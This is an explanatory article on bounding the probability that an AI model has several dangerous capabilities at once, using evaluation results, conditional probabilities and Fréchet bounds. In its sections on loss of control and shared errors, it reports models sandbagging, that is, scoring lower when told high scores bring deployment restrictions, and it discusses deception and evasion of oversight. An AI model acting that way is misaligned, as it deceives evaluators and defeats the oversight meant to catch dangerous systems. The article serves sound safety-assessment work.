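# Estimating how likely an AI system is to have several dangerous capabilities at once

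## What capability evaluations report, and why combinations matter

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something, such as break into a computer network or guide an amateur through laboratory work on a virus, that would let it or a person using it cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests on new general-purpose models, mostly large language models with access to software tools, and usually report the results one domain at a time. However, several of the gravest scenarios in the literature on AI risk require more than one capability in the same system. The chance that a model has all of them at once is a joint probability. It can't be calculated from the separate results for each domain alone, because it also depends on how strongly the capabilities tend to occur together, and there is much less evidence about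 that.

### Testing one capability at a time

Lists of the relevant domains are similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) is a research agenda that grew out of an international meeting in May 2026. It lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy.

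The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several methods for testing capabilities. Some tests are question sets or hacking puzzles (capture-the-flag exercises) that software can grade. Others ask a model for a long piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol, which a grader scores for feasibility. Agent tasks have the model act step by step in a simulated environment, such as a mock computer network. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not. In one such comparison, non-experts who used leading models to write protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

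The institute reports results separately for each domain, and they cover models released up to October 2025, so they are already a year old. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. On tests of self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers and keeps running there, success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. On open-ended biology questions, the best models scored up to 60% above a baseline of human experts with PhDs. Each of these numbers has its own scale, so the 60% success rate on replication can't be compared with the 60% margin over experts in biology.

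The institute's trend lines are hard to combine because each one tracks the best model so far in its domain, and the best model on hacking tasks may not be the best on replication tasks. The lines therefore don't show how often a single model does well at both.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation, such as a bad prompt, the wrong tools or too little effort by the evaluators. Elicitation can change scores substantially. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in late 2024, the best external scaffolds (software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools or break up its work) raised average success on a well-known set of programming problems by almost 40% over a minimal set-up. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, therefore treats the worst behaviour that testers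 find as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Developers use thresholds to turn these scores into decisions. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Typically, a developer sets a capability level in some domain, tests new models against it, and adds safeguards or holds a model back if it reaches that level. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers have since classified some of their closed models, whose weights they do not publish, as "High" risk for cyber and biological misuse, according to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues).

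Each of these decisions is a yes or no about a named domain. The claim behind it, called a threshold event, is that a system meets a stated level of one capability. The decision does not specify how likely that event is. A developer who "cannot rule out" a threshold event may think it 5% or 60% likely, and might add the same safeguards in either case.

### Scenarios that need several capabilities

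The standard case is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. In the international safety report, Bengio and colleagues hold that a system would need a range of advanced capabilities to bring this about. They list seven candidates:

- agentic capability, which covers planning and acting autonomously towards a goal
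- deception
- theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want
- situational awareness, which includes recognising a test as a test
- evasion of oversight
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation

Experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities would be enough, or how strong each capability would have to be. Seven capabilities give 120 possible combinations of two or more, even before considering their levels.

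The capabilities in a combination also have to work together. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would have to use its capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, and skill at each one does not guarantee that it can do this. Evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute found a small example of this in biology. Models could look up the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish, for example because they failed to put the sequences in the right order.

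Researchers who have looked for a rule that connects the parts to the whole mostly report that they do not have one. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, among them strategic deception, situational awareness and autonomous replication, in systems available up to mid-2025. They graded the evidence for each property and then declined to merge the grades into a composite estimate. Threat models treat the properties as necessary contributors, they point out, without establishing that the full set would be sufficient, and no validated model specifies how they combine. (Their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability.)

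They criticize experimenters for testing each property largely in isolation, although one may be a precondition for another. For example, a model that cannot tell a test from real use would struggle to underperform in the test on purpose. Ratings from isolated experiments could therefore be too high or too low.

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe some experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment. If that happens in a cyber evaluation, the cyber score partly reflects deception, so the probabilities that an assessor takes from the cyber and deception test suites are not separate estimates of the two capabilities.

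*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) has the same gap in its mathematical model of testing. The model places every danger on a single scale of severity, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test detects something. The model can be used to calculate, for instance, how late testers are likely to notice that a system has crossed a threshold, but it can't represent a system that is strong at hacking and weak at deception. Bova and colleagues list the extension to several related measures as an open question. They consider it important because they think the greatest risks come from agents that combine capabilities such as long-horizon planning, scheming and collusion, and they add that a combination may be more severe than the same level of each danger alone.

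Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, set out to give policymakers practical advice on loss of control. They left the composition of capabilities, and thresholds for them, out of scope. They wrote instead about where people deploy a system and what access and permissions they give it, because researchers understand so little about how capabilities contribute to loss of control. All three groups describe a lack of evidence, which is compatible with a joint probability that is high, low or close to zero.

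Many harms do not require a combination of dangerous capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. It also objects to any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because the factors that matter differ between pathways. In biological misuse, for example, a model that gives a novice sound laboratory advice does not need to copy itself or deceive anyone, because the person supplies the intent, physical work and persistence. For this kind of harm, the result for the single domain is close to the right quantity, and a very low joint probability across several domains would not be reassuring.

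### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

Suppose an assessor studies one model's test results and estimates a probability of 0.30 that the model meets a stated threshold for cyber offence, 0.20 that it meets one for self-replication, and 0.10 that it meets one for deceiving its overseers. Each is a marginal probability, meaning the probability that the model meets one threshold, whether or not it meets the others.

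Take cyber offence and self-replication first, and suppose for illustration that the model has a 0.12 probability of meeting both thresholds.

| | Meets the replication threshold | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the cyber threshold | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Does not meet it | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Marginal probabilities are named for their place in the margins of the table. The 0.12 in the top left cell is the joint probability, and the other three cells can be found from it and the marginals by subtraction. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another holds. If the model meets the cyber threshold, the probability that it also meets the replication threshold is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40, twice the marginal probability of 0.20. In the other direction, if the model meets the replication threshold, the probability that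 it also meets the cyber threshold is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60.

Two events are independent when the conditional probability equals the marginal one, so learning that one event occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. The joint probability is then the product of the marginals, here 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, and the four inner cells would hold 0.06, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.56. Both versions of the table have the same totals, so an assessor who has only the per-domain results cannot tell which version is correct, or whether either is.

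Multiplying the probabilities of the three threshold events gives a 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.006 chance that all three occur, or six in a thousand. This calculation is right only if the events are independent. That is a demanding condition for three events, because every pair must be independent and the third event must be equally likely whether or not the other two both occur. Without independence, the product could match the true probability only by accident.

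The rule that always holds uses conditional probabilities:

P(cyber and replication and deception) = P(cyber) × P(replication given cyber) × P(deception given cyber and replication)

If the 0.40 from the table stays the same and the last factor is 0.25, rather than the 0.10 it would be under independence, the result is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.03. This is five times the first answer, although the three marginals are the same. Even larger values are consistent with those marginals.

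There are decent reasons to doubt independence here. A system that copies its own weights to new servers uses software and security skills that a cyber evaluation probably also tests. Uuk and colleagues link both replication and strategic deception to situational awareness, and a shared precondition tends to make two capabilities appear together. Neither reason provides a number, so an assessor who rejects 0.006 on these grounds still needs another estimate.

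The same three marginals give a very different figure for a harm that any one of the capabilities could cause. The relevant probability is that of at least one threshold event, which under independence is 1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.496. For cyber offence and self-replication alone, positive dependence that raises the joint probability from 0.06 to 0.12 lowers the probability of at least one event from 0.44 to 0.38. If the two capabilities do tend to occur together, an assessor who assumes independence will underestimate the risk of harms that need both and overestimate the risk of harms that need only one.

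## Defining the event and turning scores into probabilities

"The probability that a model has both capabilities" can mean at least four things, and the correlation between the capabilities may differ for each. The meanings differ in what varies, or the unit of repetition, which can be runs of a model, models, or possible states of the world given the evidence. An evaluation score usually describes runs or tasks, while a decision to release a model depends on what the assessor should believe about that model. To get from the score to that belief, the assessor needs a threshold, a prior, and a judgement of how good the tests were.

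### Four meanings of "both"

The same phrase can refer to a probability

- over runs: how often one fixed model succeeds at both tasks in a single run
- over models: what share of some population of models meets both thresholds
- as a credence: how strongly an assessor should believe, on uncertain evidence, that one particular model meets both thresholds
- by a date: how likely it is that at least one model will meet both thresholds by, say, the end of 2027

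This example uses twenty invented models. Ten are strong and succeed at 80% of hacking tasks and 80% of replication tasks. The other ten are weak and succeed at 20% of each. In each run, a model attempts one task of each kind, with a separate budget for each. For any one model, the two results are independent. The last column of the table shows the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when the variables are independent and 1 when they always agree.

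| What varies | Hacking | Replication | Both | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of one strong model, separate budgets | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Runs of one strong model, one shared budget | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Runs of all twenty models, pooled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Models, counted by whether they succeed at 75% or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

With separate budgets, the two skills correlate perfectly across models but not at all across runs of any one model. An evaluator who pools the runs of all twenty models gets a correlation of 0.36, which is wrong both across models and within one model. If each run instead has a single budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, a common measure of computing effort), the correlation across runs becomes negative. The model can't use the same tokens for both hacking and replication, so in this example the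 two failures never occur in the same run.

Psychologists have the same problem with people. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the usual reason, which is that when two kinds of performance draw on one resource, people who have more of it do better at both, but the relation need not hold within one person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a study by Fisher and colleagues that compared correlations between people with correlations within individuals in six samples. Fear and avoidance correlated only positively between people, but results within individuals varied, with no correlation in one subgroup and a negative one in a small portion of people.

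*Statistics is not measurement* concludes from such cases that variation between individuals is uninformative about variation within one. That may be right about how one model's results vary between runs, but population data can still inform a credence. An assessor who knows only that a new model resembles the twenty above can reasonably start from the share of them that meets both thresholds. It would be a mistake, though, to use the correlation of 1 across models to predict how often one model succeeds at both tasks in a run.

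Run-to-run variation can be large in real tests. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) reports that on several of its twelve tasks, runs scored either near the best score or zero. Of 288 runs, 88 scored zero. The benchmark's time limit included delays at the model's provider, and 15 of the 36 DeepSeek V4 Pro runs hit that limit. If such a delay cut short a run that contained two tasks, both could fail together, and their scores would be positively correlated across runs for reasons unrelated to skill.

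A forecast for a given date also depends on how many models will be released by then and how alike they are. Suppose there will be ten, each with a 5% chance of meeting both thresholds. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one meets both is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. If the models all succeed or fail together because their developers use the same methods, the probability is 0.05. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, according to *More compute, more capability*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). One model might therefore meet the cyber threshold in spring and its successor the replication threshold in autumn, without either meeting both.

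The 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in the running example are credences about one model, and so is every joint probability calculated from them. The model either meets the cyber threshold or it doesn't, and the 0.30 describes the assessor's uncertainty about which is true. A positive correlation between two such events means that learning that the model meets one threshold should raise the assessor's credence in the other. (Whether the model can use both capabilities in one run is a further question, which calls for a test of the combined task.)

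An assessor can form credences of this kind without a population of models. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) infers several abilities of one system from its successes and failures on tasks that need different mixtures of those abilities. For example, if a system does well on tasks that need navigation and on tasks that need memory, its failure on another task is more likely to have a cause other than poor navigation or memory.

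Evidence can create a correlation between capabilities. Suppose the assessor starts with a credence of 0.50 in each of two capabilities and treats them as independent. The model then fails a task that any system with both would certainly pass. It must now have only the first capability, only the second, or neither, each with probability one third. The phi coefficient falls from 0 to −0.50, although the model has not changed.

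### From a pass rate to a probability

The UK AI Security Institute's 60% for self-replication is a frequency of success, not the probability of a threshold event. That probability depends heavily on the success rate that the threshold requires. If a model passes 30 of 50 independent tasks, and the assessor began with no view about its true pass rate, the probability that the true rate is above 50% is 0.92, and the probability that it is above 75% is less than 0.01.

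An average pass rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. A model with a 60% pass rate might solve every task six times in ten, or solve 60% of the tasks every time and the rest never. Given ten attempts at each task, the first model would almost certainly solve all of them at least once, while the second would still fail 40% of them. The first model is much more useful to an attacker who can retry after a failure.

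Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, distinguish these cases by giving each prompt its own unknown pass rate. They run the prompts repeatedly and estimate quantities such as the number of prompts with a pass rate above a chosen level. The same formula applies to a whole test suite if the assessor assumes its tasks are independent draws from one pool.

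Suppose the threshold for cyber offence is a true pass rate above 75% on tasks from such a pool, and the model passes 41 of 50, or 82%. The assessor needs a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about the pass rate before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Combining it with 41 passes and 9 failures gives a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown proportions, with parameters 1 + 41 = 42 and 1 + 9 = 10. The probability of the threshold event is the area of that curve above 0.75:

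P(true pass rate > 0.75) = 1 − F(0.75; 42, 10) = 0.85

Here F is the beta distribution's cumulative distribution function, which is built into most spreadsheets. The true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.69 and 0.90. The answer is close to the 82% pass rate only by coincidence.

With so few tasks, the prior affects the result. An assessor who expected a rate nearer one half might use a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 5. The same 41 passes would give a distribution with parameters 46 and 14, and the probability of the threshold event would fall from 0.85 to 0.64. With 410 passes in 500 tasks, that probability would be above 0.999 with either prior. An assessor who reports a threshold probability from a small test therefore has to report the prior too.

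Error bars based on the normal distribution are unreliable at this scale. When a model passes every task or none, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known pass rates and found that with 100 questions, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the uniform-prior calculation above or the Wilson interval, a classical formula for proportions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals were reliable on small tests, containing the true value about 95% of the time overall. Intervals from resampling the data contained it 83% of the time, and only 69% with 15 items.

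All of this assumes that the tasks are independent. Llewellyn and Gray say in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* that test prompts often aren't. Several hacking puzzles may require exploiting the same kind of software flaw, and a model that can exploit it will solve them all. If the 50 tasks carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, the 0.85 drops to about 0.74. Running each task ten times doesn't help much with this, because the 500 results still come from only 50 tasks.

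*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation data are usually nested in this way, and proposes hierarchical models that estimate the variation at each level. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar case. Its mixed models also estimate how hard each item is, and in the paper's tests they estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. However, these models rest on more assumptions about the data.

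### Tasks and elicitation

The 0.85 is the probability that the model's pass rate is high on this type of task, with these tools and this budget, which is not yet the probability that it can do the real task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cyber questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but that real tasks don't come from it.

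The error can go in either direction. AISI's practice networks are easier targets than real ones in important respects, so AISI limited its claim about Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, to attacks on small, weakly defended systems where the model already had network access. Biology has a clearer example. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that leading models help non-experts write virus-recovery protocols, but it also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing a multi-step procedure. A high probability that a model meets a protocol-writing threshold is therefore weak evidence that it can help a novice complete the laboratory work.

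An assessor can quantify this doubt. Suppose a model above the 75% level has a 0.50 chance of being able to do the real activity, and a model below it has a 0.10 chance. If the assessed model has a 0.85 chance of being above that level, the probability that it can do the real activity is 0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.44. The 0.50 and 0.10 are judgements, and more test tasks of the same type would do little to improve them.

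Poor elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart cite a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in the original test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A larger token budget can also reveal more capability. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks of roughly 14 hours. On one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model that AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

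Test results are therefore lower bounds on capability. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, say that capability evaluations establish upper bounds, because evaluators push the model to its limits. But they also accept that tests can't prove a capability is absent, which means a low score can't be an upper bound. At best, it shows the most that those evaluators could get the model to do. That may be enough to judge the risk of misuse by amateurs, who are unlikely to get more out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart think it is much less reassuring about a system acting for itself, which might use abilities that no evaluator found.

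When a test doesn't find a capability, that is evidence the system lacks it, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to detect the capability if it was there. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the probability of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If the system has only just crossed, S is near zero and the tests will probably miss it. If S = 1, the probability of detection is 0.63 and the probability of a miss is 0.37. Suppose the assessor initially gave a probability of 0.40 that the system could self-replicate, and the tests found nothing. Bayes' rule then gives 0.40 × 0.37 / (0.40 × 0.37 + 0.60), or about 0.20, which is one way to arrive at the figure in the running example.

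### Errors that the domains share

The same team often tests a model in several domains with the same scaffold, budget and prompting style. If any of these is inadequate, the scores for hacking, replication and deception may all be too low. An assessor who underestimates one marginal probability for this reason has probably underestimated the others too.

The best evidence that such errors cross domains comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on five sets of problems in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Letting the models submit answers repeatedly, rather than once, raised performance on all five sets by 6 to 17 percentage points. Increasing the token budget beyond the usual published level added about 12 points on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and on Humanity's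 Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), but about 1 point or less on the other three. On AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

None of those five sets measures a dangerous capability, so the size of the shared error in dangerous-capability tests is a guess. But the results suggest that the error is real and affects some domains more than others, so an assessor shouldn't scale all the scores up by the same factor.

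Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, could have a similar effect. A model that recognises tests and holds back on all of them will look weak in every domain at once. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to measure this by asking for the same hazardous knowledge under two prompts, one indicating a monitored evaluation and the other unmonitored deployment. It attributes the drop in accuracy under the evaluation prompt to sandbagging, but a model that saw both prompts as tests would show no drop. In the first phase of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors who didn't know which models were sandbagging classified all but one model incorrectly.

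Suppose the assessor in the running example thinks there is a 0.25 probability that the tests brought out much less than the model can do. The table splits the three credences accordingly, and the capabilities are independent within each column.

| | Elicitation adequate (probability 0.75) | Elicitation weak (probability 0.25) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Self-replication | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
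| Deception | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cyber offence and self-replication | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.0195 |

The overall marginals are unchanged, but the joint probabilities are now 0.09 for the pair and 0.0195 for all three, compared with 0.06 and 0.006 under independence. Doubt about the tests more than triples the probability of all three, even without assuming that one capability helps with another. If the assessor also thinks that replication uses hacking skills, the probability for the pair should be higher than 0.09, and the 0.12 from the earlier example might be reasonable. If the assessor suspects that sandbagging is the cause, the 0.25 for deception in the weak column is probably too low, because a model that hides its abilities from testers is already deceiving them.

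Better elicitation can therefore change the joint probability proportionally more than it changes the marginals. Suppose the evaluators repeat the tests with better tools and a much larger budget, and the scores barely change. The assessor then cuts the probability of weak elicitation from 0.25 to 0.05. The probability of cyber offence falls from 0.30 to 0.22 and that of self-replication from 0.20 to 0.12, while the probability of both falls from 0.09 to 0.034. If the new tests instead show that the original elicitation was weak, the probability of both rises to 0.30.

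## Finding the range that the separate probabilities allow

The marginal probabilities limit the joint probability but don't determine it. In the running example, the model has a 0.10 probability of meeting the deception threshold. The probability that it meets all three thresholds can't be higher than 0.10, because a model that meets all three also meets the deception threshold. An assessor can calculate the lowest and highest possible values, known as the Fréchet bounds, without knowing anything about the correlations. If the marginals are right, the joint probability must lie within these bounds.

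### The bounds and their proof

For two events with marginal probabilities a and b, the bounds are

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

and for K events with marginal probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_K, they are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K − (K − 1)) ≤ P(all K) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, p_K)

The upper bound holds because all K events can't occur together more often than the least likely one occurs. The lower bound follows from the probability that at least one event doesn't occur, which is at most the sum of the events' separate probabilities of not occurring, (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_K). Subtracting this sum from 1 gives the expression above. If the result is negative, the bound is zero.

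George Boole knew the two-event rule in 1854. Fréchet (1935) proved in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* that no narrower range is possible without information about dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) recount this history in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories on how risk analysts should treat events whose relationship they don't know.

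Both ends of the range are attainable. Marginal Revolution's *The Frechet Probability Bounds Super Wonky* (2015) illustrates this with a random number between 0 and 1, where each event occurs if the number lands in that event's stretch of the line. If cyber offence covers 0 to 0.30, self-replication 0 to 0.20 and deception 0 to 0.10, the stretches are nested. Whenever deception occurs the other two do as well, so the joint probability is 0.10. Something close to this would be true if AI systems always acquired the capabilities in the same order, with cyber offence first and deception last. If the stretches are instead laid end to end, with cyber offence from 0 to 0.30, self-replication from 0.30 to 0.50 and deception from 0.50 to 0.60, they don't overlap and the joint probability is 0.

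The joint probability in the running example is therefore between 0 and 0.10. The value of 0.006, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of this range, as are the 0.0195 from doubts about elicitation and the 0.03 from conditional probabilities. For cyber offence and replication alone, the range is 0 to 0.20.

The worst arrangement depends on which combination matters, and an assessor might want the probability that the model has at least two of the three capabilities. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives formulas for "at least k of n" events. In the running example, they give a range of 0 to 0.30, compared with 0.098 under independence. The probability reaches 0.30 when the model has replication in two thirds of the cases where it has the cyber capability and deception in the other third, so it never has all three. The nested arrangement,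 which makes having all three most likely, gives only 0.20 for at least two.

### Low and high marginals

Suppose instead that the three marginals are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The probabilities of a miss are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the misses don't overlap, they cover 0.6 of the line, and all three events occur together on the remaining 0.4. If the misses overlap as much as possible, they cover only 0.3, and the joint probability is 0.7. The table compares this case with the running example, both as given and with every marginal divided by ten.

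| Marginals | Lowest | Independent | Highest | Highest ÷ independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.504 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0 | 0.000006 | 0.01 | 1,667 |

The first range is the widest in absolute terms, but not knowing the dependence can cause a much larger proportional error when the marginals are low. An assessor who wrongly assumes independence can underestimate the joint probability by a factor of at most 1.4 in the first row, but by a factor of more than a thousand in the last. The ratio in the last column equals 1 divided by the product of all the marginals except the smallest, so it grows quickly as those marginals fall or as the assessor adds more capabilities.

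The lower bound is above zero only if the K marginals add up to more than K − 1. For the seven capabilities that Bengio and colleagues list for loss of control, the marginals would have to average more than 6/7, or about 0.86. At or below that average, the probability that a system has all seven could be zero.

The upper bound depends only on the smallest marginal. If new evidence halves the probability of cyber offence to 0.15, the upper bound stays at 0.10. If it instead cuts the probability of deception to 0.01, the joint probability cannot exceed 0.01, whatever the other two marginals are and however strongly the capabilities are related. An assessor who wants to rule out a combination should therefore start with the capability that seems least likely.

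In this example that capability is deception, and a low probability for deception is hard to trust. If elicitation was weak, the cap would rise to 0.25, the value for deception in the earlier table.

### Assuming positive dependence

An assessor may be unable to say how strongly two capabilities are related and still be confident that having one doesn't make the other less likely. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, define two events as positively dependent if

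P(A and B) ≥ P(A) × P(B)

or, equivalently, if P(B given A) ≥ P(B). The definition includes independence as its limiting case. Other definitions of positive dependence exist, but for two yes-or-no variables they are all equivalent, according to *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (2022).

With this assumption, the product of the marginals becomes the lower bound, and the upper bound stays the same. The range for cyber offence and replication shrinks from 0–0.20 to 0.06–0.20. If the same lower bound applies to all three capabilities, their range becomes 0.006–0.10, and someone who multiplies the marginals is reporting the lowest possible value as if it were a best estimate. With the high marginals, the range shrinks from 0.40–0.70 to 0.504–0.70.

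For three or more events, positive dependence between every pair isn't enough. The invented probabilities below have the same marginals as the running example.

| Capabilities the model has | Probability |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence and replication only | 0.12 |
| Cyber offence and deception only | 0.04 |
| Replication and deception only | 0.03 |
| Cyber offence only | 0.14 |
| Replication only | 0.05 |
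| Deception only | 0.03 |
| None | 0.59 |
| All three | 0 |

Each pair of capabilities occurs more often than it would under independence (0.12 against 0.06, 0.04 against 0.03, and 0.03 against 0.02), but the model never has all three. Knowing the exact probability of each pair can tighten the bounds on having all three, but *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) shows that the lower bound is still zero when every pair is independent and the separate probabilities are this low.

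The floor for all three requires that P(all three) is at least the product of the three marginals. This holds if each capability, taken in order, is at least as likely given the ones before it as it is on its own. Here that means P(replication given cyber) ≥ 0.20 and P(deception given cyber and replication) ≥ 0.10. The table fails the second condition because deception has probability zero when the model has both of the others.

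A stronger condition, called positive association, also guarantees the floor. It requires that no two quantities that can only rise as a model gains capabilities are negatively correlated. *Positive association of the oriented percolation cluster in randomly oriented graphs* (2017) describes it as much stronger than positive correlation between pairs. It is hard to check directly, but it holds if a single factor, such as general ability, raises the chance of every capability and nothing else connects them. The earlier table on elicitation had this structure, with weak elicitation as the factor.

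Engineers make the same kind of argument about machines. Ferson and colleagues give the example of components with a similar manufacturing and repair history, which an analyst might reasonably treat as positively dependent. AI capabilities that come from one training run look like a similar case, but there are several ways the assumption could fail:

- Developers may specialise. If one company trains its models mainly for software work and another for biology, a model that is strong in one domain is less likely to be strong in the other. (How often this happens is a question for evaluation scores across many models.)
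- A developer may remove one domain's knowledge, especially from its strongest models.
- The evidence itself may create negative dependence, as in the earlier example of a model that failed a task requiring both capabilities.

As an example of removed knowledge, suppose an outside assessor doesn't know which of two versions of a model a company is using, and thinks each equally likely. The large version has a 0.60 chance of meeting a cyber threshold, but only a 0.05 chance of meeting a biology threshold because the developer filtered virology out of its training data. The small version, which had no filtering, has chances of 0.10 and 0.25. The capabilities are independent within each version. The marginals are then 0.35 for cyber and 0.15 for biology, with a product of 0.0525, while the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0275. The product, which was supposed to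 be a floor, is almost twice the joint probability.

### When the marginals are uncertain too

So far each marginal has been a single number, but it can also be an interval. An assessor who can't choose between the two priors in the earlier cyber example can use the whole interval between their results, from 0.64 to 0.85.

This is easy to do with the Fréchet bounds, because raising a marginal never lowers either bound. The assessor calculates the lower bound from the low ends of the intervals and the upper bound from the high ends. In the running example, an assessor who doesn't want to guess how likely it is that elicitation was weak can use the two columns of the elicitation table as the ends of the intervals: 0.20–0.60 for cyber offence, 0.10–0.50 for replication and 0.05–0.25 for deception.

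| Assumption about dependence | Range for all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.25 |
| Product is the floor | 0.001 to 0.25 |
| Independence | 0.001 to 0.075 |

Errors in the marginals can shift the lower bound more than the upper bound. If each of the high marginals could be off by 0.05 in either direction, the upper bound rises from 0.70 to 0.75, but the lower bound falls from 0.40 to 0.25 because the errors in all three marginals add up.

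Interval calculations can give too wide a range when the same uncertain number appears twice in a formula. If two events with probabilities a and b are independent, the probability of at least one is a + b − ab. With the intervals for cyber offence and replication, calculating each term separately and then subtracting gives a range of 0 to 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) uses each number once and gives the correct range, 0.28 to 0.80.

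This general approach is called probability bounds analysis. It carries bounds through a calculation instead of single values, and lets the analyst make a different assumption about dependence at each step. For an uncertain quantity such as a pass rate, the analyst uses a probability box, or p-box, a pair of curves that enclose every cumulative distribution the analyst considers possible. For more complicated combinations of events, a computer can find the bounds by linear programming. This method treats the probability of each possible set of capabilities as an unknown and finds the highest and lowest probabilities of the combination that fit the marginals. Three capabilities give 8 unknowns and seven give 128, which is still a small problem.

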